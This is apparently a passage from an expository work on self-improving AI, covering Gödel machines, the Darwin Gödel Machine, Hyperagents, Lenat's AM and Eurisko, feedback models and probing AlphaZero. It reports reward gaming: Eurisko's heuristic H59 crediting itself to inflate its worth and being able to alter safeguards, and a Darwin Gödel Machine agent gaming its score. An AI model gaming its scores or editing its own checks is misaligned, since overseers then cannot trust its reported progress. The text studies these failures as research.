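The Gödel machine's initial program contains an ordinary problem solver, which works on the machine's tasks, and a proof searcher. Schmidhuber's survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) says the searcher has axioms about the hardware and the machine's own program, along with whatever is known about the environment. It also has a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as its total future reward. The searcher generates pairs of a program that would change the machine's code and a possible proof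 that running this program would increase utility. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine runs the program paired with it.

The proof must show more than that the new version would be better than the old one. If $U$ is the expected utility, it must establish that

$$U(\text{rewrite now}) > U(\text{keep searching})$$

Suppose that a machine expects a total reward of 100 if it never changes, and that a rewrite would raise this to 105. The improvement alone does not justify the rewrite, because the search might soon find one that raises the total to 120. The machine may go ahead only if it can prove that 105 is more than it would expect from continuing to search, with all the better rewrites it might find. (The value of rewriting now also counts any further rewrites that the new version could make.)

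*Gödel Machines*, the report that introduced the design, describes every such rewrite as "globally optimal" because the machine must first prove that looking for alternatives is not worthwhile. A program that accepts any small improvement can reach a point where every small change makes it worse, although a large change would make it much better. The required proof prevents the Gödel machine from getting stuck like this through a hasty rewrite.

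But the rewrite is optimal only according to the machine's own axioms and utility function. If the axioms wrongly state that the power never fails, the machine can prove that it is safe to delete its backups. It also cannot make a useful change unless it can prove the change useful. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argued that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That is true of provable rewrites, but engineers often change programs because a test went well, without proving the change useful.

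### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

We probably cannot prove that a realistic change to a system would improve it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it edit files and run programs. Whether a new tool for running tests helps such an agent depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms that cover the model's billions of parameters and every task users might give the agent.

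The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher uses a version of universal search, which runs all possible proof-generating programs side by side. Each additional bit of length halves a program's share of the time. If the right program is 100 bits long, finding it can take about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, times as long as running it. The method is optimal only in the sense that this factor does not grow as the problems get harder. Schmidhuber pointed out that the machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof justifying the rewrite.

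A system may also be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg's result about predictors is more specific, since it means that a very general predictor can't be proved to work, even when it does.

No part of a Gödel machine is fixed, because even the proof searcher can be replaced. However, the original axioms and utility function determine which rewrite the machine can accept first, and each version must prove that switching to the next is worthwhile. Any transfer to new tasks is also theoretical, and a proof covers exactly the situations that the axioms describe.

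### Rewriting by test

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang, Hu and their colleagues, replaces proof with experiment. It begins with a single coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files. The agent's code also determines the language model's instructions and the order of the agent's steps. The system changes this code but never the language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work.

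It keeps an archive of agents and adds to it as follows:

1. It selects a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and a record of its attempt at a task. It then proposes one general improvement and describes it as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It starts with ten, and gets more if it does well.
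5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have produced few working offspring. With $\alpha$ as the agent's score from 0 to 1 and $n$ as its number of working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

An archive of three agents might look like this:

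| Agent | Score | Working offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

B is the most likely choice because it has not yet led to anything. C could also be chosen, since a weak agent sometimes contains an idea that becomes useful later.

After producing 80 agents, the system had raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects. On the same 200 tasks, a leading open-source agent designed by people and using the same model scored 51.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the system's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored only 30.7%, against 14.2% for the original. Part of the drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is probably due to luck, because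 an agent that comes first among many on a small sample tends to do worse on a larger one.

The improvements were sensible engineering. One agent learned to view a few lines instead of an entire file, and to replace a single passage of text. Another checked whether its solution had changed only the tests, and tried again if so. Others made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. Two of the final winner's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

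### What the improvement depended on

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the highest-scoring agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

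Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit damaged everything that followed. The third row, where the original agent made all the changes, is the best test of self-improvement. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So most of the gain didn't require the agents to become better at editing agents, but a substantial part apparently did. About half the agents from the full system could still edit code, compared with a third when the original agent did all the editing.

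These comparisons are not conclusive. The full system's ten-point lead on Polyglot is unlikely to be due to chance, since three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the full system also had a considerably larger budget. A run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without the archive each produced the same number of agents for about $10,000.

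The best agents also did better than the original one with other models, but the size of the difference varied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the same model's score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. An agent that had evolved on one benchmark also beat the original on the other, by 14.7 points when it moved from SWE-bench to Polyglot and 4.5 in the opposite direction. This is evidence against mere memorisation of the tasks, which was a real possibility because o1 saw the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed improvements. (In a separate experiment, one agent did find a way to game its score.)

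The language model affected the results at least as much as the code around it. For most of the Polyglot results, the agents attempted the tasks with o3-mini, a cheaper model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the original agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it solved 32.0% of the full benchmark, slightly more than the 30.7% that the best agent achieved with o3-mini after self-improvement. The system could not have made this substitution itself, because the model was frozen. The archive, the choice of parents, the tests and o1's first analysis of each failure were also fixed.

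SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, selected because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which rates the benchmark "Flawed", reports that OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Neither fault explains the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model and largely the same tests. But the scores are weaker evidence of real programming skill than they seemed in 2025, and o1 may sometimes have proposed repairs to an agent that had solved its problem.

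### Choosing parents by their descendants

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of its system of the same name, states that better performance on coding challenges means the system has also become better at improving itself. The system relies on this assumption. The two abilities are related, since editing an agent is a programming task, but an agent can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

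The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50% but its descendants average 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants average 55%. Selecting by the agents' own scores would favor A, but B has been the better source of further improvements. This measure, called clade-level metaproductivity, is meant to approximate the original Gödel machine, whose proof must also account for the later consequences of a rewrite. The scores of actual descendants roughly estimate those consequences.

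Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, criticised the archive for a different reason. A useful tool that evolves on one branch never reaches the others, so most of the variety goes unused. Their system selects two parents at a time and shows each the code changes and records of both. With newer models, it reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems switched to a stronger model partway through, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, but the rise from 20% is not all due to self-improvement.

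### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions o1 followed to analyze a failure and propose a repair, and no agent could change them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove this restriction, partly because the earlier method makes sense only for programming. In their example, getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

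A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds remaining. It determines how to analyse failures and what to change, and it can edit any part of the program, including its own code. The main experiments kept fixed the language model, the tasks, the tests and the method for choosing which earlier version to modify.

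On Polyglot, the new system's gains were about the same as its predecessor's, so an editable improver brought no clear advantage in programming. Zhang and colleagues then tried two other tasks. In one, an agent read a scientific paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, the agent wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised with rewards for walking forwards, and the final test asked for one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. These are median test scores over five runs:

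| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted is not statistically significant, but they at least matched it without anyone adapting the improvement procedure. In the robot test, the hyperagents usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted version often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

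The scores of zero on paper review make the progress look larger than it was, since a coin flip would get half the answers right. The original agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so the first part of the improvement was learning to use that format. A median of zero also doesn't mean that every run failed. Without an archive, the confidence interval for paper review extended from 0 to 0.56, which suggests that some runs solved the format problem and then did fairly well.

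### Did the improver improve?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the finished runs and gave them the unfamiliar job of producing an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts and could not change itself during the test, so any difference in results would come from what the meta agents had learned about improvement in the earlier runs.

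| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the task agent | 0.10 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved nothing on the same test. This comparison is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an improver became better at improving. It comes close to the first of the two results that Luo and colleagues require, which is that an improver uses what it has learned to deal with failures it has not encountered before.

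Some of what the meta agents had learned is easy to see in their code. One wrote a program that recorded every generation's scores and checked whether they were rising. Others kept written notes for later generations. One set of notes recorded that a version had been too harsh on the papers it reviewed, and that a later one had overcorrected and accepted 94% of them. The notes also included a plan for a version with stricter criteria for rejection. A human engineer would keep similar records, but the original meta agent had no such memory.

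Luo and colleagues' second requirement is that the improved improver should also be better at revising itself. The evidence for this is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues let the transferred hyperagents continue to modify themselves for 200 rounds of olympiad grading, and the best agents reached a median score of 0.64. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61, and the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have helped mainly at the beginning, possibly because the grading task also had a strict answer format. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

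It also describes hyperagents as potentially able to improve at any computable task. This is true of any program that can write arbitrary code, and Lu's theorem implies that self-rewriting cannot extend what such a program can compute in principle.

Zhang and colleagues report some preliminary success in letting the agents modify how parents are chosen. In their main experiments, they kept both this process and the tests fixed, partly for stability and partly for safety. If an agent could edit its own tests, a higher score would no longer show that it had improved.

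### How close this comes to Clune's proposal

DiscoRL automates the second of Clune's three parts, the learning rule, but people supplied its architectures and games. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, which Clune also worked on, mainly redesign the software around a finished network. This is closest to his first part, architecture, although the network's own architecture never changes. In principle, a Gödel machine could work on all three parts if it could find the proofs.

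Some researchers have begun to combine these approaches. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use editing agents to design optimisers that learn. Each optimiser is a program that searches for the best solution to a numerical problem, and a small neural network learns to control the search. One agent rewrites the code for the network, the search and the training procedure. A second agent rewrites the first agent's instructions and its own. After 100 rounds, the optimisers did better than the best human designs on three kinds of problem. The scoring formula and the way of choosing parents were fixed here as well.

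An agent could in principle also train a new language model for itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper discusses letting the system rewrite its own training scripts, but leaves this for future work because training such models takes so much computation. Without this step, the system's skill at programming depends on a model that learned from human code. Its results are therefore better evidence about whether a system can get better at improving itself than about how little people need to provide at the start. DiscoRL's meta-network began with random parameters, so it is closer to Clune's original idea, but so far its learning rules have only been used to train agents to play games.

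## Why do self-improving systems stall?

Programs that improve themselves often make quick progress at first and then slow down or stop. Douglas Lenat ran into this problem with one program in the 1970s and wrote a second program to overcome it.

The first program was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM had no particular problem to solve. It began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept, and another was to try a more general version if there were few. AM arrived at the natural numbers, addition and multiplication. A heuristic about inverses led it from multiplication to divisors, and one about extreme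 cases led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

After about 200 discoveries, Lenat's program AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that his heuristics were the cause, because he had written them for sets, not numbers. He added some new ones, and the share rose slightly. To keep going without him, the program would have to discover new heuristics for each new subject it explored.

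### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat designed Eurisko to apply heuristics to its own heuristics. It stores every concept as a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game, for instance, has slots for what kind of thing it is, where to find its firing range, and how useful it has proved on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics are also units, with slots for their conditions and actions, so Eurisko can work on them the same way it works on numbers or weapons.

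Lenat, in *EURISKO*, traces one such change, to a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a long record of success.
2. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, which joined several conditions with "and". Eurisko made a copy with "or" instead.
3. The copy passed its quick test much more often, but it was never truly relevant in any more cases. Eurisko deleted it.
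4. Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Another said never to generalise that kind of test at all.
5. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and kept records. The first survived, along with a variant of the second.

So Eurisko learned something about how to change heuristics, although Lenat does not report how much the surviving rules helped later.

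Some of Eurisko's other changes caused problems. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. When he monitored it closely, he found that it looked for valuable new conjectures and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to alter. Another heuristic was a rule to remove all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible, but it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat had also wanted Eurisko to improve the code that controlled its own operation, but its attempts always produced bugs.

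### The Traveller tournament

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller. Each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under rules that fill more than a hundred pages. A fleet may have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 adjustable features. The battles involve little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet nearly always wins.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle, it listed the differences between the fleets and formulated several rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It then checked the rules against earlier battles. If more than one remained, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. This took about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing.

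Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human entrants brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun, which was the kind of fleet the game's designers had calculated was best. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships and its opponent had 1. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, and several opponents resigned almost at once.

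Eurisko had also found odd gaps in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval warfare. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, since most human players started from what would work in a real fleet.

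The organisers changed the rules for the 1982 tournament and published the final version only about a week before it began. That was too little time to start again, but some of Eurisko's heuristics were general enough to apply under the new rules. One was to set almost any feature close to an extreme but not quite at it. Eurisko won again with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time, and he withdrew it.

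Lenat did much of Eurisko's work himself. Every morning he read the results of the night's run, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. He believed that Eurisko would eventually have corrected its own mistakes, but only after wasting a great deal of time. According to Ren and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber was more sceptical in 1987 and thought that Eurisko depended on Lenat's help. There seems to be no run without that help that could settle the matter.

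### Why AM worked in the first place

Lenat changed his mind about AM after his first attempts to make a program discover heuristics failed repeatedly. Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's success depended on how it represented concepts. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example. For "set of sets", the program checks that a thing is a set and that all its members are sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept.

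Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives something mathematically meaningful. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, many of which happened to be interesting mathematics. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to a program that long usually produces nonsense.

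Heuristics were harder to improve by small changes from the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long and Lisp is not especially suited to expressing rules of thumb. Lenat divided them into smaller pieces. For example, many heuristics ended by printing something, so he created a slot for printing and moved those instructions there. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same kinds of small change began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko also created new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat hoped that this would keep the pieces short as the program's knowledge grew.

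Eurisko's results varied by subject. In 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including eleven heuristics and seven kinds of slot. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found everything useful in the field, or that he had organised its concepts too rigidly. He had better results in Traveller and in the design of three-dimensional computer chips, which few people had explored.

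Kenneth Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) points out that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting concepts, so an exhaustive search would have found it. Haase thought AM's invention of numbers was more important because it gave the program a new subject to explore. AM invented them using a heuristic called CANONIZE, which looked for a standard form for things that are alike in some way. For example, replacing every item in a list with the symbol T makes all lists of the same length identical, so the list T, T, T can stand for three.

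Lenat saw that AM had found a new concept and named it "Numbers". But the heuristic CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple ways of altering a list, such as adding or reordering items, and it could do nothing further with numbers. In *Discovery Systems*, a working paper on the same project, Haase (1987) reports that AM used CANONIZE only once. He concluded that a discovery process must be able to use its own results as new starting material, or it stops at that level, however good the results are.

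These explanations are plausible, but hardly anyone tested them. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because it did interesting things, but nobody ran follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped. Haase came closest, but his program was still unfinished when he wrote.

### The bootstrap fallacy

AM and Eurisko became the usual examples for people who think that no machine can improve itself without limit. Hall reports that these critics call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and gives three arguments for their view.

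One argument that self-improving systems stall is based on animals. Chimpanzees learn a lot, but they will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee. People learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No known mind shows runaway self-improvement. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence from anyone who predicts it in machines, but it isn't a strong reason to think it impossible, because no animal can copy its brain, edit the copy and test it.

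Another argument is that every usable learner must be narrow, because inductive bias speeds up learning but limits what a system can learn. Goldblum and colleagues' results on very different subjects are evidence against the strict version of this claim.

The argument from experience is the most convincing of the three. When Hall described this experience in 2007, researchers had been trying for fifty years to build programs that learn as people do. The programs that learned from experience could not get beyond an area their designers had chosen, and the general ones had to be programmed. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, also reached a limit on complexity. Language models have since broken this pattern by learning about a huge range of subjects. However, they got that range from human text, and no later system in this line of work has improved without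 limit. Hall's account is therefore still relevant evidence about unlimited self-improvement, though it is out of date as evidence about learning.

Hall, however, points to biological cells, which reproduce themselves. No factory can build a complete copy of itself, so an engineer who had never seen a cell might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible. The example is a good answer to anyone who argues only from past failures, but it does not show that machines can build something better than themselves, which is harder.

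Evolution is a closer comparison because, like AM, it searches among small changes and builds on what it finds, and larger structures give it more possibilities to search. Hall argues that it should have stalled at single-celled life, and since it did not, some feature of it must keep the search manageable. Lenat had tested one possible feature in a simulation of competing animals. Eurisko recorded which changes tended to occur together in successful offspring, and made them together from then on. One animal got thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. The animals improved rapidly with these rules but hardly improved with random mutations. Lenat did not claim that real DNA works this way. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet for its experiments, so its success doesn't show whether an engineer could manage with much less time and space.

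Hall was most impressed by science. An individual scientist forgets things, gets set in her ways and dies, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. When some scientists have the wrong inductive bias for a problem, the community eventually finds someone with the right one. If people can build a machine that does what a scientist does, they can build many and let them work together. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some small-scale support for this argument, because it made almost no progress without its archive of different agents.

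However, science has always relied on a growing supply of researchers, instruments and new observations as well as thinking, and it may have needed that growth just to keep up its pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Science supports Hall's claim that learning can continue for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence that learning would speed up in a fixed group of machines.

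Hall concluded that unlimited improvement is possible but would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. But programming is one of the things language models do best, so one of his reasons for expecting a slow start no longer holds.

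### A simple model of feedback

The number $r$ from Turing's atomic pile can make this dispute more precise. Suppose that each round of improvement brings a gain $r$ times as large as the last. If the first gain is $G$, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$G\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = G\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

or simply $nG$ if $r$ is 1. With a first gain of 10 points, the totals are:

| Rounds | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
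|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 200 | 1,867 |

With $r$ at 0.5 the total never passes 20, while with $r$ at 1.2 the gains double about every four rounds. All three processes start with the same first gain, so a large first gain is poor evidence of which process is under way. The smaller R-Zero model, for example, gained 7.2 points in its first round and 0.6 in its second, which makes $r$ about 0.08.

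In practice $r$ changes from round to round. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each time, the gains are 10, 12, 13.2, 13.2, 11.9 and 9.5, and they keep shrinking after that, though the first three rounds alone would show acceleration.

The choice of scale also matters, because gains on a test with a maximum of 100 points must eventually shrink, even if the system is still getting better at things the test does not measure. The model also measures progress per round, not per month. If each round takes less time than the one before, monthly progress can speed up even when $r$ is 1. When $r$ is 0.5, faster rounds only bring the system to its ceiling sooner.

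### What lowers the return

The easiest improvements usually come first, and the number of possibilities to search grows quickly. AM's 115 initial concepts form 13,225 ordered pairs. If a program combined every pair and kept all the results, the next round would have about 178 million pairs. Haase notes that this growth is exponential once concepts feed back into the process. The program has to get much better at choosing what to try just to keep finding good concepts at the same rate.

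A self-improving system also has to recognise a good result, and weak verifiers let bad changes build up. In Lenat's program Eurisko, the heuristic H59 got a high worth because the program gave credit to any rule listed as a discoverer. Lenat caught this by watching what the heuristic did. Had no one noticed, later rounds would have built on the error, much as language models that judge their own answers can reinforce their mistakes.

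An improver, the part of a system that finds improvements, takes more computation to test than an ordinary idea does. Eurisko needed about ten times as much effort to test a heuristic as to test a concept, because it might have to create and examine a dozen concepts to find out whether the heuristic was useful. A system that works on its own improver can therefore make fewer attempts with the same amount of computation.

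Finally, some questions need experiments. Lenat thought that automated discovery suits only subjects in which a program can run experiments or simulate them. He also noted that a program that learns from a simulator based on Newton's mechanics might rediscover Newton's laws but won't find Einstein's. Real experiments can supply what the simulator lacks, but they are slow.

Designers can raise $r$ as well. Lenat did so when he broke heuristics into shorter pieces, but that was his idea and not Eurisko's.

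### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies now use language models in their research to develop the next ones. If better models make this research more productive, $r$ could rise. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have a stake in what it shows.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used an index of automation to estimate that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of development.

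These two findings are compatible. Suppose that 26% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, now took no time at all, and the rest took as long as before. The whole would then go

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to make half of the work instantaneous. The sum is only a rough guide, since Claude may also speed up work that it does not lead, and people have to spend time checking what it does.

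OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

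Neither company's figures give a value for $r$. Calculating $r$ would require knowing how much each model contributed to the next, separately from new chips, more data and more staff.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. In these cases, at least, writing and running code did not hold the agents back. But two cases are very few, and both companies have since released stronger models.

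## What can be found out about the system that results?

The researchers who rejected the agents' work could read it and decide what was wrong. People examining a trained network have much less to read. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers, turns those into another 16,384, and so on through 20 layers. Anyone with the code and weights can calculate all these numbers exactly, but none of them has a label such as "the king is in danger".

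Someone may have access to a system, and so be able to run it, copy it and inspect its parts, without understanding it well enough to explain what it does or predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. McGrath and colleagues compare this problem to a picture whose pixels have been scrambled by a fixed rule. The file still contains the same information, but people can no longer see what the picture shows. Even a system's designers may be in this position. Oh and colleagues wrote all the code for DiscoRL, but they had to run experiments to find out what its unlabelled predictions tracked.

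People can have access to a learned system for years without understanding it, as the Go program KataGo shows. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and anyone has been able to download it since 2019. Many professionals and enthusiasts used it to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then found a weakness that let them beat it almost every time, and as far as they could tell, nobody had exploited it before (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

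Nobody can check such a program on every possible Go position, and Legg's theorem suggests that researchers won't have proofs for very general learners either. They therefore have to study a trained system by experiment, much as they would an animal, although they can measure and change anything inside the system.

### When AlphaZero learned human concepts

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a concept from the numbers in one layer. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of those numbers, the prediction is

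$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$$

The researchers took up to 100,000 positions from human games and used ordinary software to calculate the value of each concept, such as how freely one side's pieces can move. They then chose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ that best predicted these values, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They tested the probe on 30,000 other positions.

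For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of its squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors from always guessing the average}}$$

Suppose three positions have mobility scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 2.5, 4 and 5.5. Its squared errors total 0.5, compared with 8 for guessing 4 every time, so $r^2$ is about 0.94. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself, and its success would then be poor evidence about the network.

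They repeated this for every layer at many points in a training run of a million steps. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from human concepts, to see which ones mattered to it at each stage. The concepts appeared in a fairly clear order:

| Training steps | What AlphaZero learned |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | That having more or better pieces is an advantage |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility |
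| 25,000–60,000 | The standard opening moves |
| About 128,000 | Values for each kind of piece close to those in chess books |

By 64,000 training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish 8's overall score for a position, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network had learned to look at least one move ahead without help from the search.

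Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, reached similar conclusions just by comparing games played by versions from different stages, before he saw the other results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged the value of pieces, and that by 64,000 steps the main improvement was in king safety.

The probes predicted some concepts poorly, such as how many pawns stood on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and for a few concepts their accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. Most of the poorly predicted concepts involved pawns. This may be a fault of the method, because a board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, and the penalty may not let a probe use enough numbers to track them all. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

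McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In all twelve where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end, but AlphaZero's network has to take more account of what might happen next.

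Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to know what it has learned. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random numbers. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, two of the networks gave a probability of about 90% to a knight move called the Berlin defence. The other two gave almost as much to a pawn move. The two moves are about equally good, so nobody could have worked out which one a network would rate higher by studying the rules and the training code without running it.

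### From reading a concept to changing it

A successful probe shows only that some numbers in the network vary with a concept. The network may not use those numbers, or they may encode something that usually occurs with the concept. Researchers can test this by changing the numbers and seeing whether the output changes.

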